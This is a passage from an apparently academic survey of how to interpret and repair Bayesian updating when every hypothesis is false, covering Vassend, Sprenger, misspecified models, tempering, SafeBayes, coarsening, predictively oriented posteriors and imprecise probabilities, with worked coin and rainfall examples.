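Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) raised the objection about commitment in *The humble Bayesian*. They agree that statisticians should check their models but want to keep Bayesian comparisons between them. According to Vassend, they hold that statistical models are neither true nor false, and they recommend stating odds instead of probabilities. Someone who favors one model over another at odds of 5 to 1 has not claimed that either is true.

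Odds do avoid the arithmetic of the interpretive problem. Suppose a statistician compares the hypotheses that a bent coin lands heads 50 percent and 80 percent of the time, and then sees seven heads and three tails. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other:

(0.8⁷ · 0.2³) / (0.5⁷ · 0.5³) ≈ 1.72.

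No step requires the probabilities of all the hypotheses to add up to 1.

Vassend replies that this does not solve the problem, because it is just as unclear what odds of 5 to 1 mean between two models that are neither true nor false. He also thinks that models do have truth values. A statistical model is true if one of its hypotheses is true and its background assumptions hold, and false otherwise. If both models are known to be false, and the odds are a ratio of credences in their truth, then the odds are 0 divided by 0.

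The Bayes factor is easier to defend. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, which is a fact about their predictions whether or not either is true. In *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (2015), Morey and colleagues stress that such evidence is always relative to a rival hypothesis. They imagine two teams testing whether men and women have equally good working memory, using forty people of each sex. The women score higher by 0.2 standard deviations. Both teams compare exact equality with a range of possible differences, weighted by how plausible they consider each one. One team gives the most weight to differences near zero, and the data favour equality by a factor of about 3. The other team expects any difference to be moderate, and the factor is about 4.

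Morey and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the teams asked slightly different questions. The factor of 3 means that exact equality predicted these scores better than one particular rival did, but it is not a reason to believe in exact equality, which is almost certainly false. But a statistician who wants final odds needs starting odds, and the quality of the predictions does not explain what those odds mean. Morey and colleagues compare statistical evidence to the statistician's idea of a population, which is useful even though no single real group may correspond to it. They leave researchers to judge how well evidence about a model stands in for evidence about the world.

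### Close enough to be true

Perhaps the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is approximately true. Suppose a parcel weighs 2.02 kilograms and an error of less than 0.15 kilograms is acceptable. Then the hypotheses that it weighs 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 kilograms are all approximately true. Someone who knows the parcel's weight should give each hypothesis a probability of 1, for a total of 3.

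Physicists are in a similar position with the atomic nucleus. For some purposes they treat it as a drop of liquid and for others as a set of shells. The two models contradict each other, but a physicist may think each is more likely than not to be approximately true. The addition rule then seems to give "one or the other" a probability above 1.

Vassend shows that this is not yet a contradiction, because the addition rule applies only to claims that cannot both be true, and two rival hypotheses can both be approximately true. The problem arises in updating, because Bayes' theorem also requires mutually exclusive hypotheses. If the hypotheses form a continuous range, as slopes do, and closeness to the truth varies smoothly along it, then either none of them is approximately true or infinitely many are.

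Combinations such as "1.9 and 2.0 are approximately true but 2.1 is not" are one way to restore exclusive possibilities. Three hypotheses have eight combinations, twenty have more than a million, and a continuous range has too many for ordinary probabilities. Vassend's other worry is that nobody could say how likely the data would be under such a combination. This is easy for the parcel, because the combination means that the mass is above 1.85 kilograms and no more than 1.95. But the forecaster cannot translate the combinations this way, because there is no exact slope for the approximate ones to be close to.

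The forecaster or the sender could also keep only widely spaced hypotheses. Of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 kilograms, only 2.0 is within 0.15 of the parcel's mass. But that means throwing out 1.9 and 2.1 only because they are too close to 2.0, and a different tolerance would require a different list.

### The probability of being closest to the truth

Vassend proposes that the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is closer to the truth than any of its rivals. This satisfies the axioms because, unless there is a tie, one hypothesis on the list must be closest even if all are false. Ties can happen when one model contains another, for example when a family of curves includes the straight lines.

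He argues that people often know enough to set such probabilities sensibly. Suppose the forecaster knows that no fall in pressure means no rain, and that each fall of 10 hectopascals adds at most 5 millimetres of rain. A line with slope 6 then predicts too much rain for every fall, and a line with slope 5 is always closer. So if slope 5 is on the list, slope 6 cannot be closest, and its probability should be 0.

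On this reading, a probability depends on which rivals are on the list. Suppose a coin's true rate of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely:

| Rates compared | Probability that 20% is closest | Probability that 60% is closest | Probability that 80% is closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| 20%, 60% and 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adding the 60 percent hypothesis lowers the probability of the 80 percent hypothesis more than that of the 20 percent hypothesis, because 60 is closer to 80. The odds between the original 20 and 80 percent hypotheses change from 1:1 to 4:3, even though nobody has learned anything about the coin.

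The probability also depends on how people measure closeness, and the right measure again seems to depend on what the forecast is for. A gardener who cares equally about falls of 10 and 20 hectopascals should say that slope 2 is closest, since its errors total 1 millimetre, compared with 2 for slope 1 and 4 for slope 3. A flood forecaster who cares only about the largest falls should say slope 3. They may agree about every fact in the rainfall table even though the gardener gives slope 2 a probability of 1 and the forecaster gives it 0.

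In a later published paper, Vassend concludes that practical aims help to determine whether a probability of this kind is rational. This departs greatly from the standard theory, in which a person's aims affect how they should use a credence but not what it should be. A defender of the standard theory could answer that the gardener and the flood forecaster are considering two different propositions, "slope 2 is closest for ordinary weather" and "slope 2 is closest for storms", and that they should agree on the credence for each. That seems right, but if they use the same prior, model and data, Bayes' theorem gives them both the same number for slope 2, which cannot be right for both propositions.

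There is a more serious difficulty about the data. To update, a statistician needs to know how likely the data are if a hypothesis is closest to the truth, but a model specifies only how likely they are if the hypothesis is exactly true. Suppose the bent coin in fact lands heads either 60 or 90 percent of the time, with equal probability, and a statistician compares only 50 and 80 percent. If the true rate is 60 percent, then 50 percent is closest, and if it is 90 percent, then 80 percent is closest. After seven heads and three tails, the two ways of calculating give opposite answers:

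| Calculation | Probability for 50% | Probability for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the tosses, treating each listed rate as exactly true | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| After the tosses, using the rates the coin might really have | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The statistician's model favours 80 percent, although someone who knew the two possible rates would be fairly confident that 50 percent was closest.

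Vassend anticipates part of this. He says that his probability is an attitude towards the hypothesis itself, "namely the attitude that" the hypothesis is closest to the truth. He distinguishes this from a credence in the proposition "80 percent is closest", because a statistical model contains hypotheses about the coin but no propositions about which is closest. But it is hard to see what attitude someone has who assigns 0.63 to 80 percent being closest while having a credence of 0.21 that it is. In the coin example, the gap would shrink if the statistician compared many closely spaced rates, because the closest one would then be almost exactly right. Adding more slopes would not help the forecaster in the same way, because no straight line matches the curve.

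### Supposing that the model is true

Sprenger avoids this difficulty by reading every probability in a statistical model as conditional on the supposition that the model is true. He starts from three claims that cannot all hold: a positive probability for a hypothesis is a degree of belief that it is true, the hypothesis belongs to a certain model, and everyone knows that the model is false. Since scientists do use false models, he gives up the first claim. On his view, the forecaster who gives slope 2 a probability of 0.6 means that she is 60 percent confident that the slope is 2, supposing that rainfall is proportional to the fall in pressure apart from random errors.

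The probability of the data is now no longer a problem. Sprenger's example is a fair die, which has a 1/36 chance of landing on six twice in two rolls. This is true even if no perfectly fair die exists, because the claim is about what would happen if one did. Under the supposition, exactly one slope is true, so the axioms hold, and each slope assigns the data the chance they would have if that slope were true.

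Vassend objects that the starting probabilities are harder to settle, because many strange worlds contain an exact straight-line relation between pressure and rain, and the forecaster has to decide which of them to imagine. Sprenger accepts that the supposition does not determine these probabilities. People may choose different ones, follow a convention, or, as Vassend suggests, favour the hypotheses they think are closest to the truth. Sprenger therefore regards the two proposals as compatible.

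Nobody has to act on the resulting probabilities as they stand. Sprenger compares the forecaster to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path while ignoring air resistance. The engineer then uses experience to correct the answer, and the calculation does not determine how large the correction should be.

Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, argues that Sprenger has confused two kinds of supposition. Ernest Adams gave the standard illustration. Kennedy was certainly shot, so if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. But it does not follow that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have. The first conditional adds a supposition to what people already know, while the second allows the supposition to override some of that knowledge.

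The difference affects how likely the data are. Suppose a climate scientist considers the hypothesis that humans are not warming the planet. If the scientist adds this to what is already known, including that the planet is warming, then something else must be causing the warming, perhaps the sun, and the records should show signs of that cause. If the scientist instead imagines a world in which humans had no effect, that world would probably have no warming and no signs of another cause.

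Ordinary conditionalization uses the first kind of supposition. A model known to be false requires the second, because it contradicts what people already know. Sprenger could say that he always means the second kind, and parts of his paper suggest that he does. Dethier replies that the probabilities would then describe what someone ought to believe in a different world, and asks why that should matter to anyone testing a hypothesis in this one. He adds that Sprenger may not need an answer, since he already leaves it to scientists to judge how far to trust each model. But then that trust depends mostly on the scientists' judgment, and the probability is only a starting point.

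### Translating one reading into the other

Vassend argues that his reading and Sprenger's are formally interchangeable. To imagine that rain follows some straight line, the forecaster should presumably imagine the worlds most like this one in which it does, which requires ranking worlds by similarity. Any such ranking also ranks the slopes. Slope 3 is closer to the truth than slope 2 if some world in which slope 3 is true is more like the actual world than every world in which slope 2 is true. Conversely, someone with a ranking of slopes can rank each world by the highest-ranked slope that is true in it.

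This translates rankings, but probabilities are harder to translate. Vassend writes Sprenger's probability for H, when H' is its only rival, as the conditional probability of H given "H or H'". With ordinary conditional probabilities, adding a third hypothesis doesn't change the odds between the first two. In the example with the rates 20, 60 and 80 percent, the odds of being closest changed from 1:1 to 4:3, so ordinary conditional probabilities cannot reproduce them.

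A different rule, which David Lewis called imaging, does match the probabilities of being closest. It moves the credence in each world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. When the supposition is that one of the three rates is exactly right, credence that the coin lands heads 67 percent of the time moves to 60 percent, and credence in 75 percent moves to 80 percent. The totals are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the same as the probabilities of being closest. Imaging is a way of supposing that something had been so, and that kind of supposition overrides what people know.

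Even then, the two match only until data arrive. The statistician who saw seven heads in ten tosses first supposed that one of the two listed rates was true, then updated, and reached 0.63 for the rate of 80 percent. Someone who first updates their credences about the coin's real rate, and then asks which listed rate is closest to it, reaches 0.21 for the same rate.

Whether the arguments for coherence apply also depends on which reading we choose. People can bet on which slope will prove closest for ordinary weather, because years of rainfall records would settle the bet. Incoherent prices would expose them to a sure loss, but the model does not give them the right probabilities for updating those prices. On Sprenger's reading the model does give the right probabilities, but a bet on slope 2 given that the model is true is void in every world the forecaster thinks possible. The forecaster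 therefore cannot lose money on it in any of those worlds, even at a price that breaks the probability axioms.

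## Where does Bayesian updating lead when every hypothesis is false?

Forecasters and linguists update the probabilities of false hypotheses, whatever those probabilities mean. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses a misspecified model if none of them gives the true probabilities of the data. Updating within such a model cannot lead to the truth, but with enough data it usually leads to the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. There are important exceptions, and statisticians have proposed several changes to the updating rule to deal with them.

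### Why the nearest hypothesis usually wins

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time and that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. They start out thinking the two equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds on the 40 percent hypothesis by 0.4/0.7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3. A head and a tail together multiply them by 0.24/0.21, or about 1.14. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1 in favor of the 40 percent hypothesis.

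The divergences of the two hypotheses from the truth are 0.020 and 0.087. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the logarithm of the odds. In general, if two hypotheses have divergences D₁ and D₂ from the truth, the odds on the first after n observations are typically around

e^(n·(D₂ − D₁)).

After 100 tosses, the 70 percent hypothesis is still ahead in about one run in seven, but after 1,000 tosses it is ahead in fewer than one run in two thousand.

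Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior (the probabilities after updating) ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for much larger models, such as the set of all smooth curves, and worked out how quickly the posterior concentrates. Their theorem has two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to the one with the smallest divergence. The model must also be simple enough that all the other hypotheses fit into a limited number of groups, each of which the data can distinguish from that hypothesis. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the usual condition on the prior is not enough.

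Updating toward the nearest hypothesis often works well. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who assumes bell-curve errors can still learn the right curve through the data when the errors have another shape. But the nearest hypothesis may be badly wrong about something that matters. If a model contains only bell curves, updating leads to the one with the true mean and standard deviation. That curve gives a result at least six standard deviations from the mean a probability of about two in a billion. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can make such a result 14 million times as likely. They admit that anyone would soon notice a case this extreme, but a milder excess of rare events could go unnoticed for a long time.

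### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

Now suppose the two hypotheses are a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads. A fair coin is equally far from both, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60 percent hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a random walk with equal steps up and down.

The odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. An excess of 12 heads gives odds of about 130 to 1, whether it comes from 12 tosses or a million. As the tosses continue, the share of heads gets closer to one half, but the typical excess of one side over the other grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often the posterior stays moderate:

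| Tosses | Runs in which both hypotheses keep a probability above 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

In the other runs, the person is more than 99 percent sure of one false hypothesis, and each hypothesis is the favored one in half of these runs. Someone who kept tossing forever would switch between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other infinitely often. Berk's theorem allows this because it determines which hypotheses the probability concentrates on, but not how it divides among them.

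An exact tie is unusual, but near-ties cause similar problems. If the hypotheses are 42 and 60 percent, the first is closer to the truth, and its probability eventually approaches 100 percent. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis has a probability above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of runs. This happens in more than 1 percent of runs for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees assign such high probabilities to them. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind gave a tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999, using only 739 positions in their DNA. Biologists now commonly print the probability of a branching only if it is below 100 percent, because most are 100 percent. Yet different assumptions about how DNA changes can lead to conflicting trees, each with very strong support.

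To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that had split from a common ancestor at once, so no two were more closely related than any other two. They analysed the data with a model that allowed only the three trees that group the species into two pairs. The model also assumed, falsely, that every position in the DNA changes at the same rate. In 97 percent of the largest data sets, one of the trees received a probability above 99 percent.

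In another simulation, one of the three trees was true, but the species had split at almost the same time. With 10,000 positions, the true tree received a probability below 1 percent in a quarter of the data sets, and a wrong tree received over 99 percent in 16.6 percent of them. In real data, neighbouring positions may also not change independently, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause of the extreme probabilities, because it should matter most in genes, while the most extreme probabilities tend to come from DNA outside them.

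*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes the same pattern, in which an analysis gives one model a probability near 1 and then, after a slight change in the data, gives another model a probability just as high. The paper documents overconfidence in prominent applications in economics and neuroscience. In regression, it finds that the risk of overconfidence is greatest when the models approximate the data in very different ways, have many adjustable parameters they do not share, and underestimate how much the data vary.

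In the coin example, it is fair to blame the person who left 50 percent off the list of hypotheses. Even a prior probability of one in a million would typically be enough for 50 percent to overtake the 40 percent hypothesis within about 700 tosses. Advice to include the true hypothesis is less help to a biologist, who doesn't know how to write down the true process by which DNA changes.

### When updating misses the best hypothesis

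When several hypotheses tie for nearest to the truth, updating at least ends up with one of them. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found cases where a single hypothesis is nearest but updating stays far from it for a long time.

They simulated an outcome that depended on 4 of 50 possible inputs, plus random error. They compared models that used none of the inputs, the first, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the random errors had the same variance everywhere. In one experiment this was true, and standard Bayesian updating performed excellently. In the other, a fair coin decided the type of each data point. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the point was generated as in the first experiment, but with twice the error variance, so the average error variance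 was the same in both experiments.

The zero points lie exactly on the line that the analysis should find. The nearest hypothesis uses the right four inputs with the right coefficients, so it also gives the best possible estimate of the average outcome. But the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. According to the longer 2014 version, the squared error was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis until about 100 data points.

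Updating eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the assumption about errors was true, the extra inputs made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited inputs updating would never recover, though they say their experiments do not prove this.

This happens because Bayesian predictions average over hypotheses, and an average can be closer to the truth than any hypothesis in it. For example, averaging a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads gives the correct chance for a fair coin. In the regression, the hypotheses with many inputs gave different predictions at most points but nearly the same prediction where all the inputs were zero. Their average therefore had a narrow spread at zero and a wide one elsewhere. This matched the real errors better than any single hypothesis could, since each one assumed the same spread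 everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. By about 90 data points, the average had outperformed the nearest hypothesis by a margin that would have had a probability of less than one in ten trillion if the model and prior had been right.

Standard updating was therefore succeeding by one measure while failing by another. A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that, when predictions are judged by logarithmic score, Bayesian averages do almost as well as the nearest hypothesis or better, even if every hypothesis is false. This doesn't much help someone who wants to know which inputs matter. Non-Bayesian methods are not obviously safer, since the 2014 version reports that several standard ones, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

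### How small an error can do harm?

Even if a model is so nearly right that nobody could tell it was false, updating with it need not give nearly the right answer. Owhadi and colleagues proved this in two theorems, both for measurements on a continuous scale.

In the first theorem, a critic may alter someone's model and prior by a fixed amount, however small. If the measurements are precise enough, the critic can find alterations that move the estimate to either end of the range the original prior allowed, or beyond. In the second, the person specifies only finitely many features of the prior, such as the expected values of the mean and the variance. Under weak conditions, priors that share all these features can lead to any answer that was possible at the start. Collecting more data does not remove the problem in either case.

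For example, someone might use two models to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. The second model is the same as the first, except that nearly all its hypotheses make values in a tiny gap around 0.5 a billion times less likely. Its only hypotheses without the gap put almost all their probability close to 1. The two models give nearly the same probability to every event, and both initially estimate the mean at 0.5. After one very precise measurement of 0.5, the first model's estimate is still 0.5, but the second's is close to 1, because the measurement fell into the gap and eliminated almost all the hypotheses that have it.

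One could reply that these models were never close in the sense that matters for updating. Owhadi and colleagues measure closeness in ways that give a narrow gap little weight, but updating depends on ratios of probabilities, and inside the gap the ratio changed by a factor of a billion. They state their results only for particular notions of closeness and say that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with a coin.

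A stricter notion helps less than one might hope, because small errors in ratios multiply. In another of their examples, the priors under consideration allow a certain event a probability of at most 0.5 before the data. If the hypotheses' probabilities for each data point may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to γ, the highest possible probability after n very precise data points is

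1 / (1 + γ^(−2n)).

With γ = 1.01, a difference of only about 1 percent, this is 0.55 after 10 data points and 0.88 after 100.

One could also object that nobody would put a gap exactly where the data later fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that finding the worst prior requires looking at the data first. That is true, but it means the theorems rule out a guarantee without showing that statisticians often go wrong. In a related paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), the problem does not appear to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

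### Giving the data less weight

The simplest repair is tempering. It raises the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power η between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

new P(H) ∝ old P(H) · P(data | H)^η.

A power of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a power of 0 ignores the data.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power η with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries a list of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the tempered probabilities before each new point. It then calculates a logarithmic penalty for each hypothesis's own prediction of that point and averages the penalties, using the tempered probabilities as weights. SafeBayes adds up these averages over all the points and selects the η with the lowest total.

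The order of these steps matters. Someone who considers a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads equally likely predicts heads with probability 0.5, for a penalty of 0.693 per toss. Averaging the two hypotheses' separate penalties instead gives 0.714. SafeBayes uses the higher figure, so it doesn't reward hypotheses that predict well only in combination.

In the regression with the zero points, SafeBayes quickly found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as much data as when the model was right, which is reasonable when half the points contain almost no information. When the model was right, it did slightly worse than ordinary updating. Grünwald and van Ommen write in their supplement that SafeBayes cannot handle some other problems with false models. A fixed power only delays the false certainty about the coin. With a power of 0.1, reaching that certainty takes about 100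 times as many tosses.

Tempered probabilities obey the axioms at any one time, but they don't change by conditionalization. Suppose someone thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent, and updates by raising the likelihood to the power 1/2. Before any tosses, their credence in two heads is 0.26 and their credence in a head on the first toss is 0.5, so their credence in a second head given a first is 0.52. But after seeing a head, they move only to 0.51. If they bet at these prices, Lewis's bets over time would guarantee them a loss.

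Grünwald and van Ommen have a partial answer. If the power is small enough, tempering gives the same probabilities as ordinary conditionalization in a different model, one where the nearest hypothesis is exactly true. This helps explain why tempering works. But writing down that model requires knowing the true probabilities, so nobody could use it to set betting prices.

### Updating on losses

Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed a more general rule in 2016. It doesn't require hypotheses to give the data any probability, only a loss, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits:

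new P(H) ∝ old P(H) · e^(−η · total loss of H).

If the loss is the logarithmic penalty, this is the same as tempering.

The rule lets the gardener and the flood forecaster get different answers from the same rainfall. Suppose they start with equal probabilities for slopes 1, 2 and 3, use η = 1, and measure loss by the error in millimetres. The gardener counts only the errors for pressure drops of 10 and 20 hectopascals, and ends up giving slope 2 a probability of 0.71. The flood forecaster counts only the error for the largest drop, and ends up giving slope 3 a probability of 0.95.

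Bissiri, Holmes and Walker justify the exponential form with a coherence requirement of their own. Updating on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's should give the same credences as updating on both days' data at once. The rule satisfies this requirement because losses add, so their exponentials multiply. Credences also still satisfy the probability axioms at each time. But the hypotheses may no longer assign probabilities to the data, so there may be no old conditional credence that the new credence could match.

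The requirement does not determine η. If the gardener measured errors in centimetres, every loss would be a tenth as large, and η would have to be ten times as large to give the same result. As data accumulate, the rule also usually concentrates on one hypothesis, even if every hypothesis on the list is bad. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) calls this a problematic collapse of uncertainty.

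### Conditioning on something less exact

In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), the rule for updating stays the same but the evidence changes. Ordinary updating asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. Miller and Dunson ask how probable it is that data from the hypothesis would come out close to the data people actually saw. In the notation of *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020), which uses the method to sort large numbers of cells into types, the new probabilities are

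P(H | distance between the ideal data and the observed data < R).

Suppose the coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, and the person counts any share of heads within 15 percentage points of 51 percent as close. A coin with a 40 or 60 percent chance of heads would almost certainly come that close, so the probabilities of those two hypotheses stay at one half each. A coin with a 70 percent chance of heads would almost never come that close, so the person can still rule it out.

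This is real conditionalization, and the claim conditioned on can be true even though the hypotheses are false. But the person seems to ignore part of what they know, since they have seen the exact count. A defender can reply that the observed data are a distorted copy of the ideal data, and that the person doesn't know the distortion. This reply treats the falsity of the model as a kind of measurement error.

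Someone still has to choose R, which can require dozens of long computer runs, as Lai (2026) notes in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. Lai adds that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. Miller and Dunson show that when the distance is relative entropy, tempering gives a good approximation that is much easier to compute.

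### Judging hypotheses by what they predict together

The newest methods give up on finding one best hypothesis. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that ordinary updating solves a minimisation problem. It chooses the probabilities Q for the hypotheses that minimise

(average over Q of each hypothesis's total logarithmic penalty) + (divergence of Q from the prior).

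They replace the first term with the total penalty for the average prediction. This small change makes a large difference to the coin with 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses:

| Method | Probability of 60% when the rival is 40% | Probability of 70% when the rival is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| Tempering with a power of 0.1 | 0.9997 | Almost 0 |
| Conditioning on a share of heads within 15 points | 0.50 | Almost 0 |
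| Predictively oriented posterior | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The last row contains the weights that make the average prediction 51 percent, the share of heads in the data. These weights are not credences that a hypothesis is true, or even that it is nearest to the truth. The 70 percent hypothesis gets a weight of 0.37 because it offsets the low prediction of the 40 percent hypothesis, although someone who had to pick one should clearly pick 40 percent.

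If the model contains the truth, the new posterior settles on it, as in ordinary updating, but otherwise it typically stays spread out however much data arrive. McLatchie and colleagues think this fits how scientists react when a theory fails. For example, the standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that conflicts with measurements, and more of the same measurements would not make anyone surer of the theory's best-fitting parameters.

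This advice is nearly the reverse of SafeBayes, which does not reward hypotheses that predict well only in combination. The advice suits a forecaster who will only use the average prediction and so has no reason to care whether any single hypothesis is good. SafeBayes suits a scientist who wants to know which inputs affect an outcome, since the quality of individual hypotheses then matters.

Predictively oriented posteriors obey the probability axioms at each time but fail the requirement of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that the new weights be calculable from the old ones and the latest observation alone. A statistician has to go back to all the data for each update. The weights are also hard to compute because their formula refers to the weights themselves. McLatchie and Sharrock (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation that statisticians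 can evaluate directly, and try it on spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* adapts the idea to tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time.

### Checking the model instead

Gelman and Shalizi keep the updating rule but also look for signs that the whole model is wrong. This is easy for the coin. In 10,000 tosses, a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time should give about 4,000 heads, and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time about 6,000, each with a standard deviation of 49. A count of 5,100 is at least 18 standard deviations from both, so the person should reject both hypotheses instead of becoming certain of one.

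Biologists do the same with evolutionary trees. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* compares trees fitted to horsefly data with trees that the fitted model generates. The two sets differ slightly in the ratio of outer to inner branch lengths, which shows that the model of how species split is wrong. Yet all the parameter estimates had passed a separate calibration test, so a model can pass one check and fail another.

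Within each model, the analyst follows the probability axioms and updates by conditionalization. Neither rule governs the move to a new model, because the old credences gave the new hypotheses no probability that could rise. Model checking also gives no guidance on what to believe when nobody can think of a better model.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

The hypotheses about the coin are false because they are so exact. A less exact hypothesis, such as "The chance of heads on each toss is between 45 and 55 percent", is true of a fair coin, and would stay true if the chance varied slightly from toss to toss in a way nobody could describe. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the actual distribution belongs to the set.

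Someone who accepts only this hypothesis can buy a bet on heads at any price up to 0.45, sell one at any price from 0.55, and refuse to trade in between. Every bet they accept has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in the set, so no combination of them guarantees a loss. They are therefore protected from a Dutch book even though they no longer have a single credence in heads.

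The usual way to update a set of probability distributions is to conditionalize each one separately, but this can make a person less certain whatever they learn. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of completely unknown bias, and a friend will say only whether they landed the same way. If the second coin has a chance p of heads, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes p if the friend says "the same" and 1 − p if the friend says "different". Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens a probability of exactly 0.5 to that whole range. Statisticians call this dilation, and Owhadi and colleagues describe their brittleness results as extreme cases of it.

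Dilation can cost money. A person who values bets by their worst case over the set would pay 0.40 for a bet that the fair coin landed heads. After either answer, the bet's worst-case value is zero, so they would sell it for 0.05 and lose 0.35 for certain.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, avoids this by judging whole plans by their worst case. It is meant for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. When the friend says "the same", the agent does not rescale each distribution. It keeps the probability that the distribution gave to this answer, and adds what the plan would have earned after the other answer. Keeping the bet is then worth

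p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

for every p. Selling it for 0.05 after this answer, and keeping it after the other, is worth 0.05/2 + (1 − p)/2, which can be as low as 0.025. The agent therefore keeps the bet, as it would have planned to do from the start.

This restores the agreement between plans and later choices that Lewis's argument was meant to protect. But the update now depends on what the agent stood to gain from events that did not happen, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its aims. The agent must also decide how much its hypotheses should leave open. A hypothesis that allows any chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent is certainly true of the coin, but gives no reason to accept any bet on the next toss at a price between 0 and 1.
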